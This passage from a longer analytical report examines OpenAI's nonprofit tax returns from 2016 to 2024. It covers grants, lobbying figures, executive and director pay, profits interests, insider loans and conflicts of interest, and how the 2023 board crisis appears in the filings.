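Suppose investors put in $1 billion and could take out at most $10 billion. The nonprofit would get nothing from this claim if the partnership paid out $3 billion over its lifetime, and $15 billion if it paid out $25 billion. A common accounting method for such partnerships calculates what each partner would receive if the partnership closed today and paid out its assets at book value. For a young company with high caps, the nonprofit would receive nothing.

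Zero was therefore probably a proper entry, since Form 990 allows book values, the partnership had allocated the nonprofit no income, and the claim was far from paying out. But an investor would have paid something for the claim, as people do for a stock option that isn't yet worth exercising. The potential payout had no upper limit, and the nonprofit controlled the company that would produce it.

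OpenAI can fairly be criticized for how little it explained. It left the column for percentage ownership blank in all three years. The space for extra notes on Schedule R was empty in 2020 and 2021, and in 2022 it contained only the partnerships' names, addresses and tax numbers. Anyone who read those schedules but not OpenAI's public posts would not have learned that the nonprofit was due everything above the caps.

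### A revenue of $44,485

The result looks strangest in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. The nonprofit had two employees that year, and its revenue consisted of $42,874 in investment income and $1,611 in donations. This revenue excludes reimbursements from OpenAI LP, which were about 92 times as large. The nonprofit's net assets of $18.6 million were essentially what remained of the donations it had received in 2019.

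In its 2022 return, OpenAI listed the whole enterprise's accomplishments alongside the charity's own expenses, as it later did for 2024. The accomplishments included ChatGPT, the image generator DALL·E 2 and the speech recognition system Whisper. Program expenses were $907,331, more than a third of which was grants.

There is no official figure for the for-profit's 2022 revenue to compare with this, but its market value gives some sense of the scale. In October 2024 the Mon Valley Independent, a Pennsylvania newspaper, ran an Associated Press report under a headline that described OpenAI as a company valued at $157 billion. That is more than 10,000 times the nonprofit's total assets at the end of that year. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the valuation includes what belonged to investors and employees, and the nonprofit's balance sheet left out almost all of its own stake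 in the company.

### The $10 million grant

In 2020 the nonprofit listed ten grants on Schedule I, the attachment for grants within the United States. The largest, $10,000,000 to UBI Charitable, an Oakland charity, accounts for all of the nonprofit's $9.5 million deficit that year. The other nine went to eight organizations, including the ACLU Foundation, Black Girls Code, Campaign Zero and the NAACP's legal defense fund, and ranged from $7,657 to $49,766. Uneven amounts like $26,708 and $42,945 may be matches for employees' donations, but OpenAI described the purpose of every grant only as "Support".

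UBI usually stands for universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, which Sam Altman has long promoted. OpenAI wrote in its 2023 return that the nonprofit had sponsored a "comprehensive basic income study", probably referring to the $10 million grant.

The nonprofit's leaders also ran another research charity. According to ProPublica, that charity's 2020 filing lists Altman as a director, Chris Clark (the nonprofit's chief operating officer) as president, and David Lansky (the nonprofit's general counsel) as general counsel. The charity ended the year owing $11.8 million more than it owned. Its operations director was Elizabeth Rhodes, known for leading a large American study of cash payments. So Altman and two of the nonprofit's officers probably had roles on both sides of the basic income project. But the filings don't show that UBI Charitable passed the money to the research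 charity, or that Altman had any formal role at UBI Charitable.

In its 2020 return, OpenAI answered "No" to the question of whether the nonprofit had made a grant to a director, founder, major donor or one of their relatives, or to an entity in which such people held more than 35 percent. That answer could be correct even if a director had close ties to the recipient, because the 35 percent test depends mainly on ownership and nobody owns a charity. Such a tie wouldn't make the grant improper, since charities often fund causes that their directors care about, but it would be a reason for the other directors to approve the grant without him. The form has no question about whether they did.

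OpenAI also reported the grant alongside a description of unrelated work. In the program section of the 2020 return, it listed $10,864,866 of expenses, 94 percent of which was grants, but the description covers GPT-3, a model that generates music, a tool for examining neural networks, and a scholarship program. It doesn't mention basic income, so anyone who skipped Schedule I would probably have assumed that the money had paid for AI research.

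### Lobbying

A charity may lobby, but only as a limited part of its work. It can elect to follow fixed dollar limits under section 501(h) of the tax code. In its 2020 return, the nonprofit reported no lobbying, no spending on lobbyists and no 501(h) election in effect. Its 2022 return includes Schedule C, the attachment for political and lobbying activity. That doesn't prove it lobbied, because a charity with an election in effect must attach the schedule even if it did no lobbying.

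In *Request for OpenAI Inc. lobbying activities*, Wiggers (2024) asked for government records on the lobbying expenses that the nonprofit had reported for 2020 through 2023, but didn't get them. The request gives a figure of $2,863,325, nearly equal to the nonprofit's total expenses in 2023, which were $2,866,846. With a budget of that size, the fixed limits would have allowed the nonprofit to spend about $293,000 on lobbying. If the figure were really lobbying, the nonprofit would have exceeded its allowance almost tenfold and put its tax exemption at risk.

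A misreading is much more likely. On the 2023 form attached to the request, *Political Campaign and Lobbying Activities*, a charity with an election reports its lobbying expenses and then its other spending on its charitable purpose. The $2,863,325 makes sense as the second amount. Subtracting it from total expenses leaves $3,521, a plausible amount for a charity with almost no staff to spend on lobbying.

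Readers could learn little about OpenAI's influence on politics from even a perfectly clear Schedule C, because a charity generally doesn't report on that schedule the lobbying done by a for-profit company it controls. After 2019, most of the people at OpenAI with a reason to lobby worked for the for-profit.

### Did the nonprofit govern the whole?

OpenAI says on its website, in *Our structure*, that the for-profit "has always been governed and controlled by the nonprofit". The returns support this claim as far as legal power is concerned. In each year from 2020 to 2022, OpenAI reported that the nonprofit controlled OpenAI LP through its general partner, and an officer signed the return under penalty of perjury.

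In these returns OpenAI also described four safeguards for the nonprofit's tax exemption:

- The nonprofit kept control of the general partner.
- The partnership agreement had to put the charitable purpose ahead of maximizing profits for the other partners.
- The partnership could not do anything that would endanger the exemption. The 2022 version adds anything contrary to the charitable purpose.
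- Contracts between the partnership and the nonprofit had to be at arm's length or better for the nonprofit.

The form has a question about written policies for joint ventures. The nonprofit had no such policy and offered these measures instead. The terms are reasonable, but all except the first depend on a partnership agreement that wasn't part of the return.

In 2020 the nonprofit called OpenAI LP its "controlled affiliate" on Schedule O of its tax return, but elsewhere in the return it answered "No" when asked if it had a "controlled entity" under section 512(b)(13) of the tax code. That section defines control of a partnership as owning more than half of the profits or capital. Both statements can be true, because the nonprofit could run the partnership while others held most of the economic interest in it.

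OpenAI made its strongest and least convincing claim in its 2022 return, where it wrote that all its related organizations were legally bound to pursue the nonprofit's mission, "unencumbered by profit incentives". A capped-profit company can have a legal duty to put the mission first, but the partnership was not free of profit incentives, since OpenAI had created it to attract investors and staff by offering them a share of the profits.

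It is harder to judge whether the directors governed the business in practice. Under the IRS's definition, four of the eight directors were independent at the end of 2020, and six of nine were two years later. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever sat on the board throughout. OpenAI estimated that in 2022 each of them worked 5 hours a week for the nonprofit and 35 for the companies it was supposed to oversee. The nonprofit spent $77,913 on legal fees in 2020, which is very little for supervising a business that expected to raise billions, though the partnership may have paid for some of the legal work. As of the 2022 return, the nonprofit still had no whistleblower policy, which would have given employees a formal way to bring concerns to the board. OpenAI wrote only that it would adopt one in a wider governance update.

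In January 2024, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2024) wrote to California's attorney general that the nonprofit might be under the effective control of its for-profit subsidiary. That reversal of the official structure would not appear on Schedule R, which records only who has the legal power to control each company.

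## Pay, equity and conflicts of interest in the returns, 2016 to 2024

The pay list in Part VII of the return is evidence of whether the nonprofit governed the business in practice. In 2016, nearly all the pay on that list came from the nonprofit. In 2024, the nonprofit paid only one person on the list, who received $12,933. The for-profit paid the people on the list a total of $1,551,673, including fees for the eight outside directors who were supposed to oversee the company.

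### Research salaries on a charity's payroll

Ilya Sutskever, the research director, received $1,900,000 in 2016, the highest pay in any of the returns and 17 percent of the nonprofit's spending that year. Siviq's copy of the data splits his pay into a $900,000 salary and a $1,000,000 bonus. Ian Goodfellow, who invented an influential method for generating images, received $808,243, including a $600,000 bonus. Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher, received $425,000, including a $250,000 bonus.

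These were probably signing bonuses. On Schedule J, OpenAI answered "No" to whether it had made any "nonfixed" payments, roughly those whose size is at the employer's discretion. A bonus written into an employment contract would fit that answer. The later drop in Sutskever's pay, to $748,908 in 2017 and $175,000 in 2018, would also fit a signing bonus, though OpenAI may also have cut his salary.

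The law lets charities pay market rates as long as the pay is reasonable for the work. A charity can defend its pay more easily if directors without a conflict of interest approve it using data on comparable jobs. OpenAI reported that its board used such data in 2016, including other organizations' Form 990s. Form 990s would have been a poor guide to researchers' pay, since OpenAI was competing with Google and Facebook to hire them, but the rules also let a charity use pay data from for-profit companies.

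By 2018 the top salaries were lower and closer together. John Schulman, a senior researcher, earned the most, at $541,667. Dario Amodei, then a research director and now head of the rival company Anthropic, earned $384,167.

### The for-profit takes over

The figures on ProPublica for Sutskever and Greg Brockman show the change of employer. They leave out benefits.

| Year | Sutskever, from the nonprofit | Sutskever, from related organizations | Brockman, from the nonprofit | Brockman, from related organizations |
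|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1,900,000 | $0 | $175,000 | $0 |
| 2017 | $748,908 | $0 | $264,201 | $0 |
| 2018 | $175,000 | $0 | $175,000 | $0 |
| 2019 | $29,167 | $234,274 | $29,167 | $12,525 |
| 2020 | $0 | $298,372 | $0 | $55,108 |
| 2021 | $0 | $278,609 | $0 | $57,442 |
| 2022 | $0 | $312,849 | $0 | $95,659 |
| 2023 | $0 | $300,000 | $0 | $65,000 |
| 2024 | $0 | $108,149 | $0 | $240,176 |

A charity's tax return lists staff who aren't officers or directors only if they are among the charity's own best-paid employees, so researchers who moved to the for-profit dropped off the return. Schulman last appears in 2019, when the nonprofit paid him $216,667 and a related organization paid him $250,265. The returns show almost nothing about what OpenAI paid AI researchers during most of the years when competition for them was fiercest.

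Chris Clark, the nonprofit's secretary and treasurer, was the only person it still paid in 2024. OpenAI estimated that he spent 10 of his 40 hours a week, or 25 percent of his time, on the nonprofit, but the nonprofit covered only 7 percent of his salary. On Schedule O, OpenAI called the split "a conservative estimate".

### Paid by the companies they oversee

Most outside directors were unpaid until 2024. Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora, received nothing from 2018 through 2023 and $140,000 in 2024. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, and Susan Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, also received $140,000 that year. The economist Lawrence Summers received $143,702, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo $127,500 each, Paul Nakasone $99,030 and Zico Kolter $53,494. Nakasone and Kolter joined partway through the year, which probably explains their lower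 fees.

The eight directors received a total of $971,226, all from related organizations. OpenAI reported that each worked five hours a week for the nonprofit and none for any related organization, so the for-profit was paying them for their work at the nonprofit.

There is a decent case for having the for-profit pay the directors. Fees of nearly $1 million would have exceeded the nonprofit's revenue for 2024 and left it less to give away. The fees also aren't extravagant for directors of a company that size. But a director who depends on a fee has some reason to stay on good terms with whoever pays it, and here the payer was the business under supervision. The risk depends on who set the fees, and it is small if the nonprofit's board set them and the for-profit only paid them. OpenAI explained on Schedule O how it had set officers' pay, but not how it had set the directors' fees.

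### Sam Altman's salary

The nonprofit has never reported paying Altman anything. His pay from related organizations began in 2019, and it closely follows a figure in California labor law. The state requires employers to pay salaried professionals who don't get overtime at least twice the minimum wage for full-time work, or:

minimum salary = 2 × hourly minimum wage × 2,080 hours

The last column applies this formula to the state's minimum wage for larger employers.

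| Year | Altman's pay | Other compensation | Total | California minimum salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2018 | $0 | $0 | $0 | – |
| 2019 | $24,143 | $3,957 | $28,100 | $49,920 |
| 2020 | $55,108 | $8,472 | $63,580 | $54,080 |
| 2021 | $58,333 | $8,459 | $66,792 | $58,240 |
| 2022 | $62,400 | $11,146 | $73,546 | $62,400 |
| 2023 | $64,957 | $11,044 | $76,001 | $64,480 |
| 2024 | $65,638 | $48,036 | $113,674 | $66,560 |

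From 2020 on, Altman's pay was within 2 percent of the legal minimum for full-time professional work every year, and in 2022 it matched that minimum to the dollar. Brockman's pay for 2020 was identical to Altman's. It looks as if OpenAI paid both men about the least it legally could.

Altman's public statements about his salary therefore hold up. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, he testified that he was "paid enough for health insurance". He earned $64,957 that year, plus $11,044 in other compensation, which is a little more than his testimony suggested but well below an executive's salary.

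Altman's other compensation more than quadrupled from 2023 to 2024, and the increase is unexplained. This column covers benefits such as health insurance and retirement contributions. Schedule J would have a breakdown, but Altman's total compensation was well below the $150,000 threshold for inclusion. Clark's benefits also rose in 2024, to $36,604, all of which is listed on Schedule J as untaxed. A more generous benefits package might account for much of both increases.

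OpenAI reported that the nonprofit's compensation committee had set Altman's pay "in a prior year". For its other officers and key employees, it answered "No" when asked whether independent people had approved the pay using comparable data. In its 2021 return, OpenAI had said that a committee of disinterested directors did this for both the chief executive and the other officers.

### Equity worth nothing on the day of the grant

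At the same hearing, Altman also said under oath that he had "no equity in OpenAI". This is harder to check because Form 990 does not list the for-profit's owners. The closest information is a note on the 2024 Schedule J, where OpenAI reported that three of the people listed in Part VII held "profits interests" issued by a related organization.

A profits interest is a share in a partnership's future gains. Leaving aside any cap, it works like this:

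holder's claim = holder's share × (value now − value at grant), or zero if the value has not risen

Suppose a partnership is worth $20 billion when it grants an employee a 1 percent profits interest. If it sold everything and closed that day, the existing owners would get the whole $20 billion and the employee would get nothing. This is what "liquidation value of $0 at grant" means in OpenAI's note. If the partnership later grew to $157 billion, the employee's claim would be 1 percent of the $137 billion increase, or $1.37 billion.

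OpenAI cited two IRS revenue procedures, 93-27 and 2001-43. Under the first, the IRS generally doesn't tax someone for receiving a profits interest in exchange for work if the interest has no liquidation value when granted. The second applies that test on the grant date even when the employee must stay for years to keep the interest. The holder therefore usually has no taxable pay at the grant or when the interest vests, even though it may be worth a great deal by then.

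The pay columns on Form 990 come from the tax forms that employers issue for wages and fees. A partner's share of profits goes on a different form, Schedule K-1, and the gain from selling a profits interest is normally a capital gain, so neither would appear as pay. OpenAI could also answer "No" when asked if it owed the special tax on pay above $1 million, because that tax is mainly on wages. The $240,176 reported for Brockman in 2024 is therefore an accurate figure for his salary but doesn't indicate his wealth.

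The reported zero is correct under tax law, but a charity that reports equity-based pay must list the people and the amounts on Schedule J. OpenAI gave only the number of people, without their names, percentages or the value of the partnership at each grant, so no one could work out from the return what the interests were worth.

The three may have been Brockman, Clark and Sutskever. Part VII lists twelve people, eight of them outside directors. In 2023, OpenAI's web page on its structure said that independent directors held no equity. If that was still true in 2024, only Altman, Brockman, Clark and Sutskever could have held an interest, and Altman claims to have no equity. The other three are also the only people with entries in Schedule J's pay table. This is decent evidence for Altman's claim, but not proof, because an outside director could have held an interest in place of one of the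 staff.

The same 2023 web page qualified Altman's statement to the Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI. It said he held none directly, but had an indirect interest through a fund at Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run, which had made a small investment in OpenAI. A tax return wouldn't have shown that interest, because a director's share in an outside fund isn't pay.

### Two years of insider loans

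ProPublica flags only the 2016 and 2017 returns for reported conflict-of-interest transactions. The 2016 entry on Schedule L is a $3,750,000 loan from Altman, which he later forgave. According to Siviq, OpenAI gave the loan's purpose as "Operations" and described Altman as "Board Member/Officer". It reported a written agreement, the board's approval and no default. Schedule L covers dealings with insiders whether they help or harm the charity, and this loan clearly helped it.

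The transaction in 2017 was most likely another loan to the nonprofit. Siviq shows that the nonprofit owed insiders $3,006,575 at the end of that year, which looks like a $3 million loan with interest. The extra $6,575 equals the interest on $3 million for 40 days at 2 percent a year, or for 80 days at 1 percent. A loan in the last months of 2017 would match OpenAI's account of a cash shortage after Elon Musk withheld funding.

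The 2018 data don't identify the lender. It could have been Altman, who had lent money before, or Reid Hoffman, who OpenAI says covered salaries during the shortage. Hoffman wasn't yet a director, but this line of the balance sheet also covers loans from other people with substantial influence over a charity, who can include large donors.

Musk's use of the charity's researchers may have been a more serious conflict than either loan. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*, Musk, then a director, asked in early 2017 for a team to help fix Autopilot, Tesla's driving software. Sutskever, Brockman, Scott Gray and Andrej Karpathy spent significant time on it, and Musk then hired Karpathy for Tesla. This is OpenAI's side of a bitter lawsuit, but the account is specific, and donations were paying the staff involved. The nonprofit paid Sutskever, Brockman and Karpathy a total of $1,437,340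 in 2017, so even a tenth of their time would have been worth about $144,000.

If Tesla got this help for free, it resembles an excess benefit transaction. But a company generally counts as an insider only if insiders own more than 35 percent of it, and Musk owned roughly a fifth of Tesla. In its 2024 return, OpenAI said it knew of no unreported excess benefit transactions from earlier years. Under the 35 percent rule, that answer can be consistent with the Autopilot story, but it is still in tension with OpenAI's public charge that Musk "leveraged OpenAI for the benefit of his for-profit ventures".

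### The payments to Shivon Zilis

Shivon Zilis, a technology investor and an executive at Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink, was on the nonprofit's board from 2020 to 2023. OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2020 lists a payment to her of $200,000 from the nonprofit that year. That was four-fifths of the nonprofit's total pay to officers and directors, and about $385 an hour for the ten hours a week that OpenAI reported she worked. The other four non-executive directors received nothing. Related organizations then paid her $100,000 in 2021 and $75,000 in 2022, bringing her total to $375,000.

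OpenAI didn't say what the $200,000 was for, but it was probably at least partly for something other than serving on the board, such as consulting. Under the IRS's definition, an independent director can receive reasonable fees for serving on the board, but no more than $10,000 for other work. In 2020 OpenAI counted four of its eight directors as independent. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever couldn't qualify because they were executives, so one other director didn't either, probably Zilis. In 2022 OpenAI counted six of nine, everyone except the three executives, so it must have counted Zilis as independent. Will Hurd, a former congressman on the board, also received $75,000 that year, and that amount was probably a director's fee.

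These payments appear only in the pay table in Part VII. A charity doesn't have to repeat compensation listed there on Schedule L, which covers deals with insiders, so someone who read only Schedule L would have missed them.

The return was even less informative about Zilis's ties to Musk. She had twins with him in 2021, but the form's definition of family covers only spouses and relatives, including in-laws, and not unmarried partners. Filers also don't have to report a job at another company owned by a former director unless that company does business with the charity.

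### Why the answers for 2024 were all "No"

For 2024, OpenAI answered "No" to every question where a "Yes" would have required a Schedule L. It reported no excess benefit transactions, no loans to or from insiders, no grants to them, and no business deals with directors, their relatives or companies in which they held more than 35 percent. It also reported no family or business relationships among its directors, officers and key employees.

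Schedule L's questions cover "the organization", which means the nonprofit and any company that tax law treats as part of it. In 2024 the nonprofit had one employee, spent $164,975 on everything except grants, and did little business with anyone. The for-profit holds the contracts for chips, data, electricity and software, so a director could be the other party to any of them without changing the nonprofit's answers.

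The gap extends to the nonprofit's own grants. In 2024 it gave $950,000 to Carnegie Mellon University, where Kolter is a professor, and $518,000 to Harvard, where Summers was a professor. Together these made up 19 percent of its grant money for the year. "No" was still the right answer, because universities have no owners. There is no sign that either man influenced the grants, which funded research on keeping advanced AI under human control. OpenAI had announced that program in December 2023, about eight months before Kolter joined the board. But readers can find the overlap only by comparing the list of grants with the directors' biographies.

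The OpenAI Startup Fund posed a different kind of conflict of interest. OpenAI announced the $100 million fund for young AI companies in 2021, with Microsoft among the investors. In February 2024, the news site Axios reported that Altman, not OpenAI, legally owned it. OpenAI said it had put the fund in his name temporarily because that was the quickest way to get started, and that he had no financial interest in it. The following month, he transferred control to Ian Hathaway, one of the fund's partners.

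None of this had to appear on the nonprofit's returns. The fund did no business with the nonprofit, so it didn't belong on Schedule L. If OpenAI is right that Altman earned nothing from the fund, it didn't belong in the pay table either. The fund was a problem because it carried OpenAI's name but belonged to OpenAI's chief executive. Altman controlled it and the nonprofit didn't, which would explain why it is missing from Schedule R, the list of related organizations, for 2021 and 2022.

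Altman's investments included Reddit, the discussion site. When Reddit prepared to sell shares to the public in early 2024, it disclosed that Altman and entities connected with him held almost 9 percent of the company. That May, OpenAI announced a deal under which it would use Reddit's posts in ChatGPT and advertise on the site, and Reddit would use OpenAI's models. Altman was chief executive of one party and a large shareholder in the other. The deal fell outside Schedule L for two independent reasons. The for-profit made it, not the nonprofit, and Altman's stake was far below 35 percent.

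OpenAI did disclose this conflict in the announcement, which gave more information about it than the return. OpenAI said that Altman was a Reddit shareholder, that its chief operating officer had led the deal and that its independent directors had approved it.

### What counts as an independent director

The count of independent directors on Form 990 does take the for-profit into account. Before counting a director as independent, a charity must also check whether the director had dealings with a related organization that would belong on Schedule L if that organization had to file one. In 2024, OpenAI counted eight of its nine directors as independent, all except Altman.

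This count is informative about the for-profit, but it rests on a loose test. D'Angelo's company, Quora, runs Poe, a chatbot service that offers OpenAI's models. Taylor co-founded Sierra, which builds customer-service software using models from OpenAI and others. Each company could buy a great deal from OpenAI and its founder would still pass the test, provided he owned no more than 35 percent of the company. OpenAI's count therefore implies that any such dealings were small or that the founders' stakes did not exceed 35 percent. The directors could still have gained from OpenAI's decisions on prices or access to its models.

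The questions also don't cover all family ties. In 2017 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy agreed to give OpenAI $30 million, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined the board. Open Philanthropy (2017) openly sought influence and considered "close involvement" with a leading AI laboratory one of its best ways to increase work on the risks of advanced AI. Karnofsky was also Dario Amodei's brother-in-law. In its 2018 return, OpenAI answered "No" to the question about family relationships among directors, officers and key employees. It had listed Amodei as one of its five highest-paid employees, a separate category, so the answer appears to have been correct.

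### OpenAI's conflict rules

OpenAI has reported a written conflict-of-interest policy since its first return, and has said that directors and officers must disclose their interests every year. At first, it gave little detail about how it enforced the policy. In 2016 the treasurer and the chief operating officer reminded people of the policy annually and answered questions. By 2018 the chief operating officer did this alone, and in 2021 OpenAI's secretary did it. In each of these years OpenAI had to state on the form whether it "regularly and consistently" monitored and enforced compliance, and a yearly reminder is a weak basis for answering yes.

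The rules OpenAI described for 2024 are stronger. Directors and officers must disclose potential conflicts as they arise, and once a year they must acknowledge their duties under the policy and fill in a disclosure form. The audit committee, made up entirely of independent directors, now oversees the process instead of an officer who reports to the chief executive. OpenAI didn't say on the return what happens after a disclosure, such as whether a director must leave the discussion, give up a vote or sell an investment. It also didn't say whether the policy applies when the for-profit makes the deal.

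## 2023 and 2024: the board crisis and access to governing documents

The conflict-of-interest policy itself would show whether a director with a conflict has to leave the room. For years, OpenAI told the IRS that the public could have a copy. Line 19 in Part VI of Form 990 requires a charity to state on Schedule O whether, and how, it made its governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements public during the year.

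### From "upon request" to "except as required by law"

In its early tax returns, OpenAI always gave the same answer about access to its governing documents, "Documents available upon request." This wording appears in Siviq's copies of the 2016 and 2020 returns and in the 2018 Schedule O (*Supplemental Information to Form 990 or 990-EZ*). OpenAI repeated it for 2021 and again for 2022, in a return that was due by November 15, 2023.

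A few weeks after that deadline, Wired asked for the documents. In January 2024 it reported that OpenAI had said its policy had changed and had supplied only a narrow financial statement that left out most of its operations. A spokesperson told Wired that OpenAI provided financial statements on request but, in line with industry standards, had not released other internal documents since 2022. DailyAI, which picked up the story, called this a retreat from OpenAI's founding principles. It also presented a much fuller promise as a quotation, but this seems to be a paraphrase of the four words.

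The spokesperson's date is hard to reconcile with the 2022 return. If OpenAI stopped providing its bylaws and conflict policy in 2022, its answer for that year was at best incomplete. But line 19 covers only what a charity did during the year, so the answer did not commit OpenAI to providing the documents later. "Available upon request" is also stock language on charities' returns, and OpenAI may have copied it from earlier returns without much thought.

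The wording changed in the next return, for 2023, which Sam Altman signed on November 13, 2024. In it, OpenAI wrote: "No documents available to the public except as required by law." OpenAI used the same sentence for 2024. The same accounting firm prepared the returns for 2022, 2023 and 2024, so the change probably came from OpenAI and not from a new preparer's template. The 2023 return also named Altman, instead of Chris Clark, as the person holding the nonprofit's books and records.

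### What the law does require

Federal law lets the public see a charity's exemption application and recent returns, but not the three items on line 19, so OpenAI was allowed to refuse Wired's request for its current bylaws and conflict policy. After a written request, a charity generally has 30 days to send copies of the documents the law does cover, unless it has posted them online.

Under state law, anyone can buy a copy of a Delaware corporation's certificate of incorporation and its amendments from the state, but not its bylaws. California has the first version of OpenAI's bylaws on file from the nonprofit's 2017 registration. That version is out of date, because it allows at most seven directors and the nonprofit had eight by the end of 2020 and nine two years later. The directors must have amended the bylaws in between, and the old text doesn't show what else they changed.

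The tax returns are a poor substitute for the governing documents. On its return for 2024, OpenAI answered "Yes" when asked about significant changes to those documents, but the only change it described was the nonprofit's new name.

California is stricter about financial statements. The state's Nonprofit Integrity Act of 2004 requires a charity with annual revenue of $2 million or more, not counting government money, to have an independent audit and let the public see the audited statements. The nonprofit was far below that threshold in 2022 and 2024, but its revenue in 2023 was $5,363,248. For that year OpenAI reported no separate audit of the nonprofit, only audited consolidated statements for the whole group. The disclosure "required by law" for 2023 therefore arguably included some information about the for-profit's finances. OpenAI could reply that the act covers only the charity's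 own figures.

### How the 2023 return records the crisis

On November 17, 2023, the board announced that Altman would leave as chief executive and as a director because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit, and twelve days later he was chief executive again. The return for 2023 records these changes as a list of dates. Part VII names thirteen people and, for eleven of them, refers to Schedule O, where OpenAI gave their periods of service. The last column of the table below is based on those dates.

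| Date in 2023 | Change | Directors left |
|---|---|---|
| January 1 | In office: Altman, Greg Brockman, Adam D'Angelo, Reid Hoffman, Will Hurd, Tasha McCauley, Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Shivon Zilis | 9 |
| February 6 | Hoffman leaves | 8 |
| February 25 | Zilis leaves | 7 |
| May 31 | Hurd leaves | 6 |
| November 19 | Altman and Brockman leave; Emmett Shear becomes chief executive | 4 |
| November 29 | McCauley, Sutskever and Toner leave; Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers join; Altman returns as chief executive but not as a director | 3 |

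The four directors who removed Altman had a majority only because departures early in the year had reduced the board from nine members to six.

The November 19 date conflicts with OpenAI's November 17 announcement, which named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive with immediate effect and listed a board of four without Altman or Brockman. The return lists both men as directors for two more days and Altman as chief executive until Shear took over. It doesn't list Murati, although the form requires a charity to list anyone who was its top manager at any point in the year. Perhaps Murati held the title only at the for-profit, or perhaps whoever prepared the list simplified the weekend's events.

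The two-day difference could matter legally. Brockman said publicly that the rest of the board met without him to dismiss Altman. The first bylaws required at least 48 hours' notice of a board meeting to every director, even if given by phone or email, so a decision made without telling Brockman would have been open to challenge if he was still a director. But those bylaws also let a majority of the directors, acting as the nonprofit's members, remove a director in writing without cause, a meeting or any notice. The other four directors could have removed both men this way and then, as the whole board, dismissed Altman as chief executive. That sequence fits the November 17 announcement better than it fits the return. The bylaws in force in 2023 may have had different rules.

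Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, received $3,720 for his ten days. OpenAI reported that he worked 40 hours a week for the nonprofit and none for related organizations, although the job was to run the whole enterprise. It also reported that a related organization had paid or reimbursed his compensation. OpenAI probably paid him the legal minimum, much as it paid Altman. The amount is exactly three weeks' pay at California's 2023 minimum salary for professionals, $1,240 a week, and his term, which ran from a Sunday to a Wednesday, fell across three Monday-to-Sunday weeks.

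### What it leaves out

In the return, OpenAI gave no reason for removing Altman or bringing him back, and didn't report how anyone voted. The account of the year's accomplishments covers the GPT-4 model and the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for managing severe risks from its models, but not the crisis. Form 990 has no question about why a chief executive left, so these omissions broke no rule.

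In its routine answers, OpenAI said it had not become aware of any significant diversion of the nonprofit's assets that year, which is evidence against theft as the hidden cause of the crisis. It reported no severance payments to anyone on the list and said the board had documented its meetings and written decisions at the time. There should therefore be a record of the decision to remove Altman, and an attorney general could demand it even though the public can't.

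The return also omits the findings of the outside inquiry into Altman's removal. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct the inquiry, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024, eight months before Altman signed the return. According to the summary, the firm found that the old board removed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It concluded that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI didn't publish a full report, so outsiders can't check the summary against the evidence.

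The for-profit very probably paid for WilmerHale's investigation into why the nonprofit's board had dismissed the for-profit's chief executive. The nonprofit's returns list legal fees of $7,685 for 2023 and none for 2024, and no contractor received more than $100,000 from it in either year. WilmerHale's work reportedly involved dozens of interviews and more than 30,000 documents, which would have cost far more. Having the for-profit pay would have been practical for a nonprofit with little cash, and it wouldn't show that the firm's judgment was compromised, but readers of the summary had reason to want to know who paid.

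OpenAI reported some improvements to its internal controls. In its 2022 return it promised a whistleblower policy, and in its 2023 return it reported having one. The audit committee approved the 2023 return, while the full board had approved the one for 2022.

### A board that elects itself

At the end of 2024 the nonprofit had nine voting directors. OpenAI reported on its tax return that the nonprofit had members who could elect directors and had to approve some of the board's decisions. These members are the directors themselves, so the board elects itself, whereas for many charities the same report would indicate a wider body that could hold the board to account. The directors also approve changes to the governing documents and "certain material transactions".

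Self-electing boards are common among charities. They have an advantage for a charity that controls a valuable company, because nobody can buy a majority of the votes, but they also leave outsiders unable to vote out bad directors. In November 2023 the staff and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, put heavy pressure on the board, but none of them had a vote. Altman's return needed the consent of the directors who had removed him, and under these rules only they could elect Taylor and Summers.

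The three directors on the board after the crisis began choosing new colleagues, and each new director could vote on later appointments. Susan Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo and Altman joined in March 2024, followed by Paul Nakasone and Zico Kolter. By the end of the year, only D'Angelo had served continuously since before the crisis. The October 2025 agreements with Delaware and California added rules about who could serve.

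### What "independent" means on the form

OpenAI counted all three of its directors as independent at the end of 2023, and eight of nine a year later. Under the IRS's instructions, directors are not independent if the charity or a related organization paid them as officers or employees during the year, which rules out Altman. Directors are also disqualified if they were paid more than $10,000 for other work, or if they or their family had dealings of the kind reported on Schedule L. The other eight directors could qualify even though the for-profit paid their directors' fees.

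The form's test for an independent director is narrower than the everyday meaning, which is having no ties that might sway the director's judgment. Friendships don't count, and under the instructions a donor can be independent no matter how much he or she gave. A small shareholding in the for-profit wouldn't disqualify a director either. The test also covers a single year, while the New York Stock Exchange looks back three years at a director's pay and employment, and requires the board to find that the director has no material relationship with the company.

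Charities count their own independent directors, and OpenAI's first count, in its 2016 return, was almost certainly wrong. OpenAI reported five voting directors, four of them independent, but ProPublica's list of the people in that return includes only three directors: Altman, Clark and Elon Musk. Clark wasn't independent because Clark was a paid executive, and Altman wasn't because his loan to the nonprofit was reported on Schedule L. Even if OpenAI failed to list two other directors, at most three of the five could have been independent.

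## 2024 to September 2025: petitions, letters and two state reviews

After Sam Altman's return in November 2023, outsiders could not tell whether the nonprofit's board could still overrule the people running the business. Form 990 has no question about that, so critics turned to the attorneys general, who can demand documents that are not public.

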